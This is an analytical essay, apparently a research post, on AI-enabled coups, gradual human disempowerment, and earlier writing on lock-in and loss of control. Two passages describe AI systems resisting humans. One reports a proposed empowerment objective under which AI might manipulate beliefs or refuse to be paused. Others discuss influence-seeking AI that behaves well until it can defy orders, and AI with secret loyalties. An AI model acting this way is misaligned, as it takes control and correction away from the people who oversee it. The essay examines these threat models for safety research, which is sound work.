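Davidson writes in his post that coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. He told Filan that coups were perhaps second to AI takeover in importance, but ahead of it "on the margin" after accounting for neglectedness. He also ranked coups above AI-enabled bioterrorism and cyberattacks, though he said he hadn't thought deeply about the comparison with terrorism.

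His reasons are mostly about motive and opportunity. Many people want more power, and the normal course of AI development will give some of them control over very powerful systems. Once in charge, they could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. By contrast, very few people want to kill everyone, and nearly all powerful people would support defences against a pandemic. The report adds that a coup in the leading AI country could ultimately give the plotters control of the rest of the world.

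These are reasons to take the risk seriously, but they don't establish that it is comparable to AI takeover. That comparison would need at least a rough probability, and Davidson doesn't offer one in the post or in his answer to Filan. He relies heavily on neglectedness, saying that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the case for working on it would be strong because so few people do. On that assumption, suppose the two risks are equally likely, and that the share of a risk one more worker removes is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it. If 300 people work on AI takeover, a newcomer does more good working on coups as long as fewer than 30 people already do. Such an argument can justify the first few dozen people switching, but it gets weaker with each one.

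### Objections and replies

#### Doesn't a loyal AI army mean that alignment worked?

A plotter needs AI that does what he wants, which is also roughly what alignment researchers are trying to build. A successful coup would therefore suggest that alignment had worked, and success at alignment might make coups easier. Filan put a version of this argument to Davidson, who replied that a president only has to *believe* that his robot army is loyal. If it secretly isn't, he can still stage the coup, and the AI systems replace him later. On this view, alignment research mainly affects who ends up in charge.

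Davidson conceded that if everyone knew alignment was unsolved, a sensible leader wouldn't trust AI with an army, so a widely known solution would raise the risk of a coup. Progress on alignment would therefore strengthen the case for moving people in the community to coup prevention, even if nobody's opinion of would-be dictators had changed.

#### Could a coup be the lesser evil?

Davidson remarked that a human takeover might be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One commenter argued from this that anyone who puts the risk of AI takeover above 10% should welcome a coup. The argument assumes that a coup would destroy 10% of the future's value, that an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of it, and that a coup would prevent a later AI takeover by ending the race to build AI.

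A reply pointed out that coups are more likely to succeed where AI takeover was unlikely anyway, because if AI systems seize a country and then hand it to the plotter as instructed, alignment was probably going well. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 30% overall, but only 5% in the cases where a plotter could succeed and stay in charge. Suppose also that AI takeover would lose all of the future's value and a coup would lose 10%. Judged by the overall figure, a coup reduces the expected loss from 30% to 10%, but in the cases where it would actually succeed, it raises the loss from 5% to 10%.

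Failed coup attempts weaken the commenter's case, because a plotter who has to trust his AI systems also makes AI takeover easier. Another participant doubted that a coup would end the race, since foreign competitors would carry on. The reply was that a country with a large enough lead could end the international race too, but not if the race was close.

Participants in the exchange did agree that each safeguard needs checking for its effect on AI takeover. Audits help against both coups and takeover, but other measures may not. The report recommends that military AI refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal. This would help against a rogue general, but people would have to trust the judgement of an AI that might be misaligned. Commenters disagreed over the broader problem. Some wanted AI with values good enough to resist any would-be dictator. Another preferred AI that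 humans can adjust, worrying that if developers got those values wrong, nobody could correct them later.

#### Won't the existing checks hold?

"AI-Enabled Coups" accepts that military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but argues that this record depends on people being able to refuse to take part, so it is weak evidence about a military and civil service that no longer need those people. To the objection that a robot army would alarm legislators, judges, journalists and much of the officer corps, the report replies that a coup wouldn't require automating the whole military, and that antitrust cases and new laws can take years.

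This reply is convincing if automation comes quickly and one group controls the best AI. If it comes slowly, or if several rivals have comparable systems, opponents of a coup could use AI too. *AI-Enabled Coups* agrees that wide access would make a coup much harder, but argues that the risk would still be serious if several companies had similarly capable systems. The disagreement is therefore largely about how concentrated AI will be, and the evidence on that is mixed.

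Another commenter worried that a cynical leader who learns from the argument that whoever controls AI could seize power might install his own allies in the AI companies. Someone replied that only one small group can win such a contest, so nearly everyone does better by cooperating to prevent it. The commenter agreed, but observed that both sides in the Cold War had kept supporting dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

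### Reused tools, or an argument that generalises?

The coup argument would be about as strong if nobody had ever worried about misaligned AI. Its distinctive premise, about human ambition and weak institutions, has better historical support than the claim that AI systems will seek power for themselves. It makes sense that the coup and takeover arguments share their other premises, since an AI system's abilities are useful to whoever directs it.

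The borrowed tools fit some parts of the problem better than others. Audits can catch a secret loyalty, but they would find nothing hidden in a robot army that openly obeys the president. Stopping such an army requires procurement rules, military law and legislators prepared to enforce them. Davidson told Filan that this open route could be enough for a coup on its own. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes rules for it, which its authors would have had little reason to do if they had only been looking for new uses for alignment research.

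The choice of topic is better evidence that the takeover argument influenced the report. In a footnote, *AI-enabled coups* sets aside the case of an AI company that grows until it owns most of a country's economy, without violence or lawbreaking. The report also discusses governments that no longer depend on taxpayers, but mainly as something that makes coups more likely. A commenter raised the concern that foreigners could lose all influence over a country with superhuman AI even if its democracy survived. Davidson takes that imbalance seriously too, and warns in *Tom Davidson*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, that the United States may come to control the most powerful systems almost alone. None of these cases requires a moment when AI seizes power, so none fits the three-step template. A report on coups can reasonably leave them out, but we would also expect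 the field to start with coups if it had simply moved to the topic closest to its old one.

Davidson also gave a tactical reason to promote the argument. He suggested that if the risk of misalignment doesn't persuade governments to slow AI development, the risk of coups might, and a slowdown would achieve many of the same goals. Someone could therefore talk about coups a great deal while still considering AI takeover the greater danger.

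## What does the gradual disempowerment paper argue, and does it break with the older picture?

In January 2025, three months before the coups report, Kulveit and five colleagues described how humans could lose control of the world without anyone taking it from them. They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems need people to work, think, fight and pay taxes, so a system that treats people too badly damages itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

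AI that does the same work better or more cheaply would remove that need. The deliberate controls would weaken too, since a strike only works against someone who needs the strikers. In a position paper published in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues also warn that AI could make existing flaws worse. If a news site already profits from making its readers angry, an AI system better at raising profits will make them angrier.

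### What people lose in each system

Earlier machines pushed workers out of some jobs and into others, but AI could eventually compete for nearly all jobs, including the ones that displaced workers would move to. Companies that keep people on the payroll or in charge of decisions would lose business to those that don't. As wages shrink, ordinary people account for a smaller share of spending, and companies have less reason to make what those people want. At first, people may get richer even as their share of the economy falls. Later, they could become poorer if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

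*Culture* here means the beliefs, customs, stories and art that people pass on to each other. Until now, all of it has had to spread through human minds, which puts some limit on how harmful it can get, because beliefs that badly harm the people who hold them tend to die out. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to cultural material themselves, so ideas could spread and change without benefiting people. People's spending power would protect them only partly, since culture also shapes what they want to buy.

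The *state* would stop needing people as soldiers and officials, as in the coups report, and also as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that might run very efficiently while its citizens had less and less influence over it. This could happen without a dictator if each ministry just kept choosing the cheaper and faster option.

### A state that lives on AI firms

A hypothetical state raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on wages and workers' spending and 20 from companies. A strike that stopped a quarter of work for a year would cost it 20 units. If the state spent 10 units a year on schools that raised wages by 15%, it would get back 12, so the schools would pay for themselves even if no minister cared about children.

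Now suppose AI replaces most workers. The state still raises 100 units, but 90 come from AI firms and 10 from workers. The same strike costs the state 2.5 units, and the same schools bring in 1.5. If three AI firms of equal size pay the 90 units, each can threaten to take 30 elsewhere.

The state still holds elections, so voters can demand schools, and a government that wants their votes can pay for those schools. But a government that doesn't care what voters want no longer has a financial reason to build schools or compromise with strikers.

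Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off but have little say in how they are governed. This combination makes them a better illustration of Kulveit and colleagues' worry than a poor country would be. Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it also still needs its workers.

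The example assumes that the state collects the 90 units. In the model from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the lasting profits from automation go to the AI's owners and can move across borders. Ordinary corporate tax collects almost none of these profits and a robot tax little more, but a levy on AI revenue does reach them. The token tax paper proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. Such a tax could fund generous benefits to replace lost wages, but it would not restore people's leverage, because the state would depend on AI firms for its income.

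### How the losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence in one system causes losses in the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and media, and the laws they win make them richer. Making up for a loss in one system can also shift the burden to another. If the state replaces lost wages with benefits, people depend on its continued willingness to pay and have no wages to fall back on if it stops.

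How bad this gets depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that losing 1 point of economic influence costs people *a* points of political influence, and that each point of political influence they lose costs them *b* more points of economic influence. An initial economic loss of 1 point then grows to

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total loss is 1.33 points, which a society could probably live with. If both are 0.9, it is 5.3 points. Once *ab* reaches 1, the losses continue until people have no influence left. So the argument depends on how strongly the systems affect each other, because weak feedback makes a loss only somewhat larger before the loss stops growing.

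Feedback can also work in people's favour. If workers who lose their jobs organise and gain half a point of political influence for each economic point they lose, *a* is −0.5. With *b* still at 0.5, the initial loss shrinks to 0.8 points. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. He writes that in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, though history is full of conflict over new technology. He thinks serious conflict could start even before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect.

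This is a good criticism of the paper's story, in which people resist very little. It is less damaging to the underlying argument, because resistance also depends on leverage. Workers can stop production only if they act before machines do most of the work.

The claim that the loss could be irreversible has the same basis. People usually correct a bad institution by withholding something it needs, but by the time the harm is obvious they may have nothing left to withhold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Dependence on AI doesn't prove that, since everyone depends on the electricity grid and governments still regulate it.

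### What the paper drops and what it keeps

| Assumption in the takeover picture | What happens to it in the paper |
|---|---|
| AI capability jumps suddenly | Dropped: steady progress is enough |
| AI systems coordinate to betray humans | Dropped: people hand over each task for ordinary reasons, such as cost |
| Individual AI systems have goals their makers didn't intend | Dropped: the systems can do what their developers ask |
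| AI becomes very capable | Kept: it has to outcompete people in almost every role |
| Humans lose control permanently | Kept: the loss could even end in extinction |

"Dropped" means only that the argument works without the assumption. Under the forum post where Kulveit and colleagues announced the paper, one of the six wrote that much of his interest in gradual disempowerment came from thinking it makes an AI takeover more likely. AI systems could easily seize a society that had already handed them its army and ministries.

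### Wouldn't loyal AI advisers warn people?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that people could use AI systems to avoid losing power. If developers learn to make systems that are faithful to the person they serve, at little extra cost, a shareholder or a minister could ask whether he would lose power under a proposed arrangement. If so, he would choose a different one. In Greenblatt's view, this doesn't require people to cooperate, because each of them only has to protect his own position.

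One author replied that competition takes place on many levels at once, and that if agreements to restrain it are hard to reach, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open." Another participant gave an example in which half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to keep AI under proper oversight, the other half think the idea is stupid, and the race to cut oversight continues. Much depends on whether bargaining gets easier when every party has a brilliant negotiator, which nobody knows.

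The researcher Steven Byrnes worried that an AI system built to satisfy foolish preferences wouldn't make its user wise, an idea he called the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". If a voter prefers not to question his beliefs, or a chief executive prefers not to disturb the status quo, a faithful assistant may respect that preference. Developers could build assistants that push people towards better judgement, but those assistants would be manipulating their users by design.

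The authors also questioned who the AI systems would be loyal to. They thought a government's systems would probably serve the government as an institution, whose leaders often serve it as much as they direct it. Greenblatt still expected shareholders, board members and officials to notice if they were about to lose power, and to act.

He makes a strong case that *some* people would keep control, but he acknowledges that power among humans might become extremely unequal. Someone who holds no shares and no office could have an excellent adviser but no way to act on its advice. His objection therefore counts much more against the paper's most distinctive claim, that even the owners lose power, than against its claim that most people do.

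### Would owners and voters lose control?

A critic in the forum discussion asked for one simple story, plausible at every step, in which shareholders lose their purchasing power. The critic's reasoning was that if people own the AI companies, the profits should flow back to them.

Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the six authors, tried to answer this in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He said that before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He also said that kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads.

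The example of the kings doesn't fit very well because English kings lost much of their power by force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and an invasion drove out James II. The aristocrats are a better match, but their decline wasn't much of a catastrophe. They mostly stayed rich and, as Duvenaud understands it, ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms.

Duvenaud expects the real danger to come later, after a long period in which people might live in luxury while the machine economy grows around them. Eventually something runs short, perhaps land or energy. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if people's incomes grew by 3% a year while the machine economy and the price of land grew by 10%, then after 30 years people would be 2.4 times richer but land would cost 17 times as much. A year's income would buy about a seventh of the land it used to. People who already own land wouldn't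 have to buy any, but they would need the state to keep protecting their title. He imagines the rest of society coming to see it as criminally wasteful to use an acre to support a few dozen humans when the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

He admitted to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting a small share of the wealth forever. The forum critic had asked about this step, and it remains the weakest part of the argument, because a small share of an enormous economy could support everyone in comfort.

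His account of voting is more convincing. Every party may promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries could prevent any of them from keeping that promise. He pointed out that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. He also thinks democracy spread because countries with educated, free citizens had better armies and more productive economies, an advantage that would disappear if machines did the fighting and the work.

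Wiblin noticed a tension here, since people without jobs would have more time than ever to make trouble. Duvenaud agreed and said this is why governments would crack down. A state can tolerate protest while most people have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all day, he thinks the state would have to restrict their freedom or collapse. But that would be the kind of open political conflict Jedlička says the paper leaves out, and the protesters might win.

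### Is this just ordinary political economy?

Much of the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" is familiar. Political scientists have long argued that rulers treat people better when they need their taxes and military service. The paper's critics on the forum also saw a familiar outcome, in which a few humans end up with the wealth and power. On that reading, gradual disempowerment is a slow route to extreme power concentration.

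Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger on the scale of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he guesses that it is about ten times less likely than either. A commenter on the paper's announcement gave about 40% to "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration, and about 10% to a takeover by scheming AI after countermeasures. The two estimates are compatible, because the commenter's 40% includes the power concentration that Davidson counts separately. So people can agree about what is likely to happen but disagree about how much of it to call gradual disempowerment.

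The paper adds to the older political economy by considering a more extreme change. Even an oil state needs engineers, police and foreign workers, and its citizens can read books and see films from countries that depend on their people. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens if the need for people falls almost to zero in every system and every country at about the same time. This has never happened, so historical cases can't settle the question.

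### Can anyone do anything about it?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and sharing the proceeds, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and limiting what AI systems may own. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. A country that insists on human oversight loses speed and money, so most of these measures would need international agreement, which is hard to get for the same reasons the measures are necessary.

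Davidson questions whether all of this needs preventing. If AI systems are well aligned and wiser than politicians, letting them make more decisions could be very good, and refusing could be a serious mistake. He also suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas the signs of a coup or an AI takeover may come too late. Mass unemployment, for example, would be hard to miss. The gradual disempowerment paper's answer would be that people become less able to respond as the problem grows. That makes waiting risky, but it leaves open what to do now.

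*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that, even for military systems alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without one, they can't say how much has happened.

### Attempts to measure it

The paper proposes tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the proportion of popular content that AI produces, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. Statisticians could start measuring some of these now, but influence is harder to observe. For example, a minister who accepts 95% of an AI system's recommendations may have lost control, or the system may be good at recommending what she already wants.

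Douglas and Duvenaud helped with a more direct attempt, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that they could make users less able to judge for themselves. Some users treated the assistant as an authority figure. Others asked for complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on their values, and appeared to follow them word for word. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations (under 1,500 in the sample) showed severe potential for disempowerment. The rate rose over time in the user feedback data, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

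These findings are weak evidence for or against the paper's argument, because the study measured the potential for harm to individuals, while the paper is about institutions that stop depending on people. Someone could think entirely for herself and still live in a state that has no reason to act on her views.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further and proposes a measure of human power as a goal for AI systems, which would try to increase people's power and distribute it fairly. Its analysis suggests that such systems might sometimes manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let people pause them. Such a refusal, even if meant to protect human power, would bring back one of the field's oldest worries, that AI systems will resist being switched off. The paper also leaves out people's ability to influence each other, which is central to politics.

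### Why the old tools don't explain this paper

The coups report replaced one step of the takeover argument and kept the rest, including a seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario without one. An audit for secret loyalties would find nothing in it, because the AI systems may be doing exactly what a company or ministry asked. Work on the problem requires economists, historians and people who design institutions, and the safety community had few of them.

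The gradual disempowerment paper came out before the coups report, and its coauthor Duvenaud had led a team at Anthropic that tested AI systems for misalignment. If existing skills had decided what the field took up next, the paper should have come well after that report, or from outsiders. Parts of it were familiar. Kulveit and colleagues describe economies and states as "aligned" or "misaligned" and worry about the same permanent catastrophe as earlier AI safety work. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch had also written about slow losses of control years before. But these precedents don't explain the paper's central claim, that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them, and that claim doesn't depend on anything the community had learned about detecting hidden goals.

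Writing a paper takes much less work than redirecting a research programme, however. Duvenaud told Wiblin that work on ordinary loss of control was still massively underfunded in absolute terms. He thought the question of how to align a whole civilisation was even more neglected in relative terms, but also "way harder to make progress on." A researcher could find his argument convincing and still keep testing models for hidden goals, because she knows how to do that.

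## Were these arguments already available before 2023?

Most of the ideas in the two 2025 papers had appeared in print before 2023. Judging the delay requires knowing whether and when anyone stated them clearly enough to act on.

### Permanent dictatorship, from 2008 to 2020

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote "The totalitarian threat" for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), after posting its main points on Econlib (2005). He asked why the worst regimes of the twentieth century hadn't lasted longer. Hitler lost a war, but Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened only when less committed leaders replaced them. Officials lost faith because they could see that people abroad were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting off foreign contact, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

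Caplan considered world government the most dangerous political development because it would have no rivals. He also worried about technology that solves the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose doubters in the ruling party, or drugs that stop the leader from ageing. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries never fell, and 25% if only one country remained. He therefore recommended keeping countries politically separate and watching governments closely when they adopt new technology.

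AI appears only in a footnote to this argument. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper, *What is a Singleton?*, that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly long enough. The coups report's section on exclusive access defends roughly the position Caplan rejected. Another chapter of the same book named domination by governments as one of the two greatest dangers of molecular manufacturing, rather than of AI. A reader in 2008 would have had to combine these ideas herself.

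She would also have had little reason to prioritize the topic. A 5% chance over 1,000 years is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly, while Hilton later guessed a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind within a hundred years. So 2008 is a poor starting date for measuring the delay.

A much better date is August 2018, when Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute, where he led the work on governing AI. He listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI:

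- lasting totalitarianism
- war between great powers
- superhuman systems with the wrong values
- "systematic value erosion from competition", in which everyone keeps giving up what they care about to keep pace with rivals

So seven years before the coups report, one of the field's leading institutes had listed dictatorship, and something close to gradual disempowerment, alongside AI takeover.

Dafoe also stated that report's central idea. He wrote that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of officers and soldiers, who had historically been a check on leaders. He thought AI could make democracies vulnerable to capture as well. But he asked other researchers to study these trends and propose safeguards rather than doing so himself. His discussion of forms of government takes up about two of the agenda's more than fifty pages, and he deliberately avoided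 saying which questions should come first. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview he gave while writing the agenda, he said that almost a dozen people in his group were working on the governance problem. They had the whole agenda to cover, from nuclear war to unemployment.

Dafoe also gave readers a reason to put off studying domestic politics, which he called generally less relevant if human-level AI was less than ten years away. Davidson and his coauthors argue the opposite, because fast progress leaves courts and legislatures less time to react. Anyone who followed Dafoe's advice and then came to expect advanced AI sooner would have become less likely to study coups.

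In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counted an "enforced dystopia" as an existential catastrophe if it destroyed nearly all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if everyone survived. He wrote that AI could monitor everything that happens in public, which might make dictatorships far more stable than Stalin's. He added that the internet and encryption also help rebels, and concluded only that there was "a credible chance" that control would win out over rebellion.

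80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes Ord at length, along with Caplan and Dafoe. In April 2024 the organisation still listed the problem as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, and knew of nobody working on it full-time. It thought Caplan's 5% estimate was much too high for a regime that never ended, but it considered any long-lasting totalitarianism worth substantial effort to avoid.

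### Losing control slowly, from 2019 to 2021

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) departs from the familiar image of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. In the first half, machine learning gets very good at pursuing easily measured goals, and outcomes get worse wherever the measure differs from the real goal. A police force that wants less reported crime might end up with AI that suppresses complaints. Shareholders might own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers merely convince them that they have influence. People would get richer for a while, and they might never agree that something had gone wrong.

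The second half describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well until humans can no longer recover from a failure. Military leaders might one day find that their automated forces ignore an order. Christiano restated the problem of delegation on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. If people hand their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other workforce to turn to, and the system could stop them from reversing the decision.

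This looks a lot like gradual disempowerment, but it implies different work. Christiano presented both halves as what happens if researchers fail at *intent alignment*, getting AI systems to try to do what people want, so an alignment researcher could agree with all of it and continue the same work. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose control even if alignment succeeds.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger came closer to that claim in ARCHES, a long research agenda published in May 2020. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They attributed this partly to the problem involving so many present and future people that no single researcher can easily pursue it. They sorted research by how many people delegate to how many AI systems, because a method that makes one assistant obey one user may not work in a society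 with many users and many assistants. They also listed social conditions that make catastrophe more likely, including the economic displacement of humans and people's growing inability to do things for themselves.

Critch turned this into a story in March 2021. Companies automate their management until they trade mostly with each other, and any company that keeps people in charge loses business. The automated companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water, and no particular company or AI system is to blame. This story already contains most of the economic part of the gradual disempowerment paper. The overlap isn't surprising, because Krueger is one of that paper's six authors.

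### How a regime could last for millions of years

The last of the early works filled a gap in Caplan's argument. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had claimed that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he admitted that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it. He could link only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

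Riedel then helped to write such a report. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do any person's work at least as well and as cheaply, would make extremely long-lasting institutions feasible. Their argument has three parts:

1. Digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed set of values almost perfectly, with copies in many places.
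2. AI systems can do all the work an institution needs to survive, so it no longer depends on people whose goals differ from its own.
3. An institution that already dominates the world could keep watch on everyone else and prevent any rival from arising, for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

The AI systems' own values might drift as they learn. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, among other remedies, restarting a copy that still has the original values, or asking many copies and following the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 10% chance of having drifted and that five copies vote. The chance that at least three of them have drifted is

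10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.9%.

With eleven copies, it falls to about 0.03%. This works only if the copies drift independently. If the same new experience changes all of them, the majority will be wrong too.

Caplan argued that dictatorships failed because the dictators' successors stopped believing in the ideology. Officials who can return to an earlier state of mind don't have that weakness. But Finnveden and colleagues start from an institution that already dominates the world, and they make claims about what is feasible rather than what is likely. They barely discuss whether anyone would want to build such an institution, and they don't explain how a small group might get the power to do so. Two and a half years later, Finnveden coauthored the coups report, which explains how a small group could seize power.

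### What researchers believed in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked how AI would cause a catastrophe. Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely a catastrophe was. In one from 2012 to 2014, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the probability at around 20%, and ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%.

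In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. The researchers worked at organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, or independently. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among these scenarios:

- *Superintelligence*: a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
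- *Influence-seeking systems*: many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually fail catastrophically, as in the second half of Christiano's account.
- *Easily measured goals*: AI systems pursue the wrong targets and humans permanently lose some influence, as in the first half.
- *War*: humans fight a catastrophic war that wouldn't have happened, or wouldn't have been catastrophic, without AI.
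- *Misuse*: people deliberately misuse AI in some other way.
- *Other scenarios*: anything else.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". Some respondents described their "other" scenarios, most of which had no public write-up.

Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar averages. Nearly two-thirds gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less, yet every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (complete certainty). In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*,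 one of the survey's authors advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the scenarios overlap.

#### Was belief broader than the work?

Respondents took a wider range of scenarios seriously than the community's discussion reflected. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined probability of 50%, but Clarke and colleagues observed that most of the community's discussion was about such scenarios. They also noted that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, though respondents thought it no more likely.

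The comparison with people and money is less clear. If the community had divided its people in proportion to these probabilities, about half would have worked on misaligned AI. Hilton guessed in 2022 that about two-thirds of the field did technical research, and not all of that was about misalignment. The overall mismatch may therefore have been modest. A commenter on the survey took its results at face value and calculated that work on cooperation would be only half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. One of the survey's authors replied that the answers were too uncertain for this calculation, and that a field of work doesn't correspond to a single scenario. Better cooperation, for example, could make both war and misalignment less likely.

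The mismatch looks larger for power grabs, which had no scenario of their own. Anyone worried about an AI-assisted dictator had to count that risk under misuse or "other". If only a third of the roughly 10% for misuse came from fear of power grabs, a proportional split of a field of 300 people would have put about ten on the problem. Even in 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working full-time on stable totalitarianism.

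The survey also contains a hint that researchers had become less convinced by the field's founding argument. Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario. Clarke and colleagues warned that some may have done so only because other scenarios now seemed likely to happen first. But the newer accounts to which researchers shifted some of that probability were also mostly about misaligned AI, so researchers could change their minds about how a takeover would happen without changing what they worked on.

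### What was new in 2025?

| Argument | Before 2023 | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the soldiers who could refuse orders | Dafoe, in a sentence about dictators | A worked account of how this enables coups, including in democracies |
| AI replaces officials and other workers | Finnveden and colleagues, for an institution already in power | The same workforce as a means of taking power, with estimates of its size |
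| One developer gets far enough ahead to dominate | Bostrom's 2006 suggestion, which Caplan rejected | Estimates of how far automated AI research could extend a lead, and who inside the company would have access |
| AI systems have secret loyalties | No clear forerunner in these works | A threat model and proposals for audits |
| People lose control by delegating | Christiano, as a failure of alignment | The claim that it could happen even if each AI system does as asked |
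| Competition pushes people out of the economy | Critch and Krueger, then Critch's story | The same process in culture and the state, and how losses in one spread to the others |
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Present in older political economy, but not central to these works | The central explanation for why all of this would be hard to reverse |

The clearest addition by Davidson and his coauthors is secret loyalty. Christiano had imagined an army that ignores its commanders, but not one that does so as part of somebody's plot. The AI workforce is a less original idea than it may seem, since Dafoe had already written about AI soldiers, and Finnveden and colleagues about AI staff. Davidson and his coauthors combined the two and asked how somebody could use such a workforce to seize power in the first place.

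The argument about gradual disempowerment changed most in its explanation. Critch had described companies that leave people behind, but he hadn't based his account on why companies and states had needed people before.

Some of the same people appear in both the earlier and the later work, including Finnveden, Krueger and Rose Hadshar. Dafoe's 2018 acknowledgements thank Hadshar, who later coauthored the coups report. Some members of the community had been thinking about these risks for years, so it didn't need to learn about them from outsiders.

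### Too vague, or clear and unheeded?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the gradual disempowerment paper when it came out. He had been "trying to say a version of this for a while now, with little success." His name for it was the "Phase 2" problem of how people stay in control of a world full of more competitive machines, even if developers align AI and prevent its misuse. He hoped the paper's more formal explanation would succeed where his had failed. He then complained that the economist Tyler Cowen had read the paper and responded to a different argument. His experience fits either reading, since he partly blamed his own explanations but also saw a better one misunderstood.

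There is good evidence that the early versions of these arguments were too vague to work on. 80,000 Hours wrote that it wasn't sure what work on AI-enabled totalitarianism would look like. Dafoe offered mostly questions. Clarke and colleagues complained that most of the alternatives to the superintelligence scenario existed only as blog posts, without the detail of a book or the rigour of a peer-reviewed paper. A student looking for a thesis topic or a funder looking for a project would have found little to choose from.

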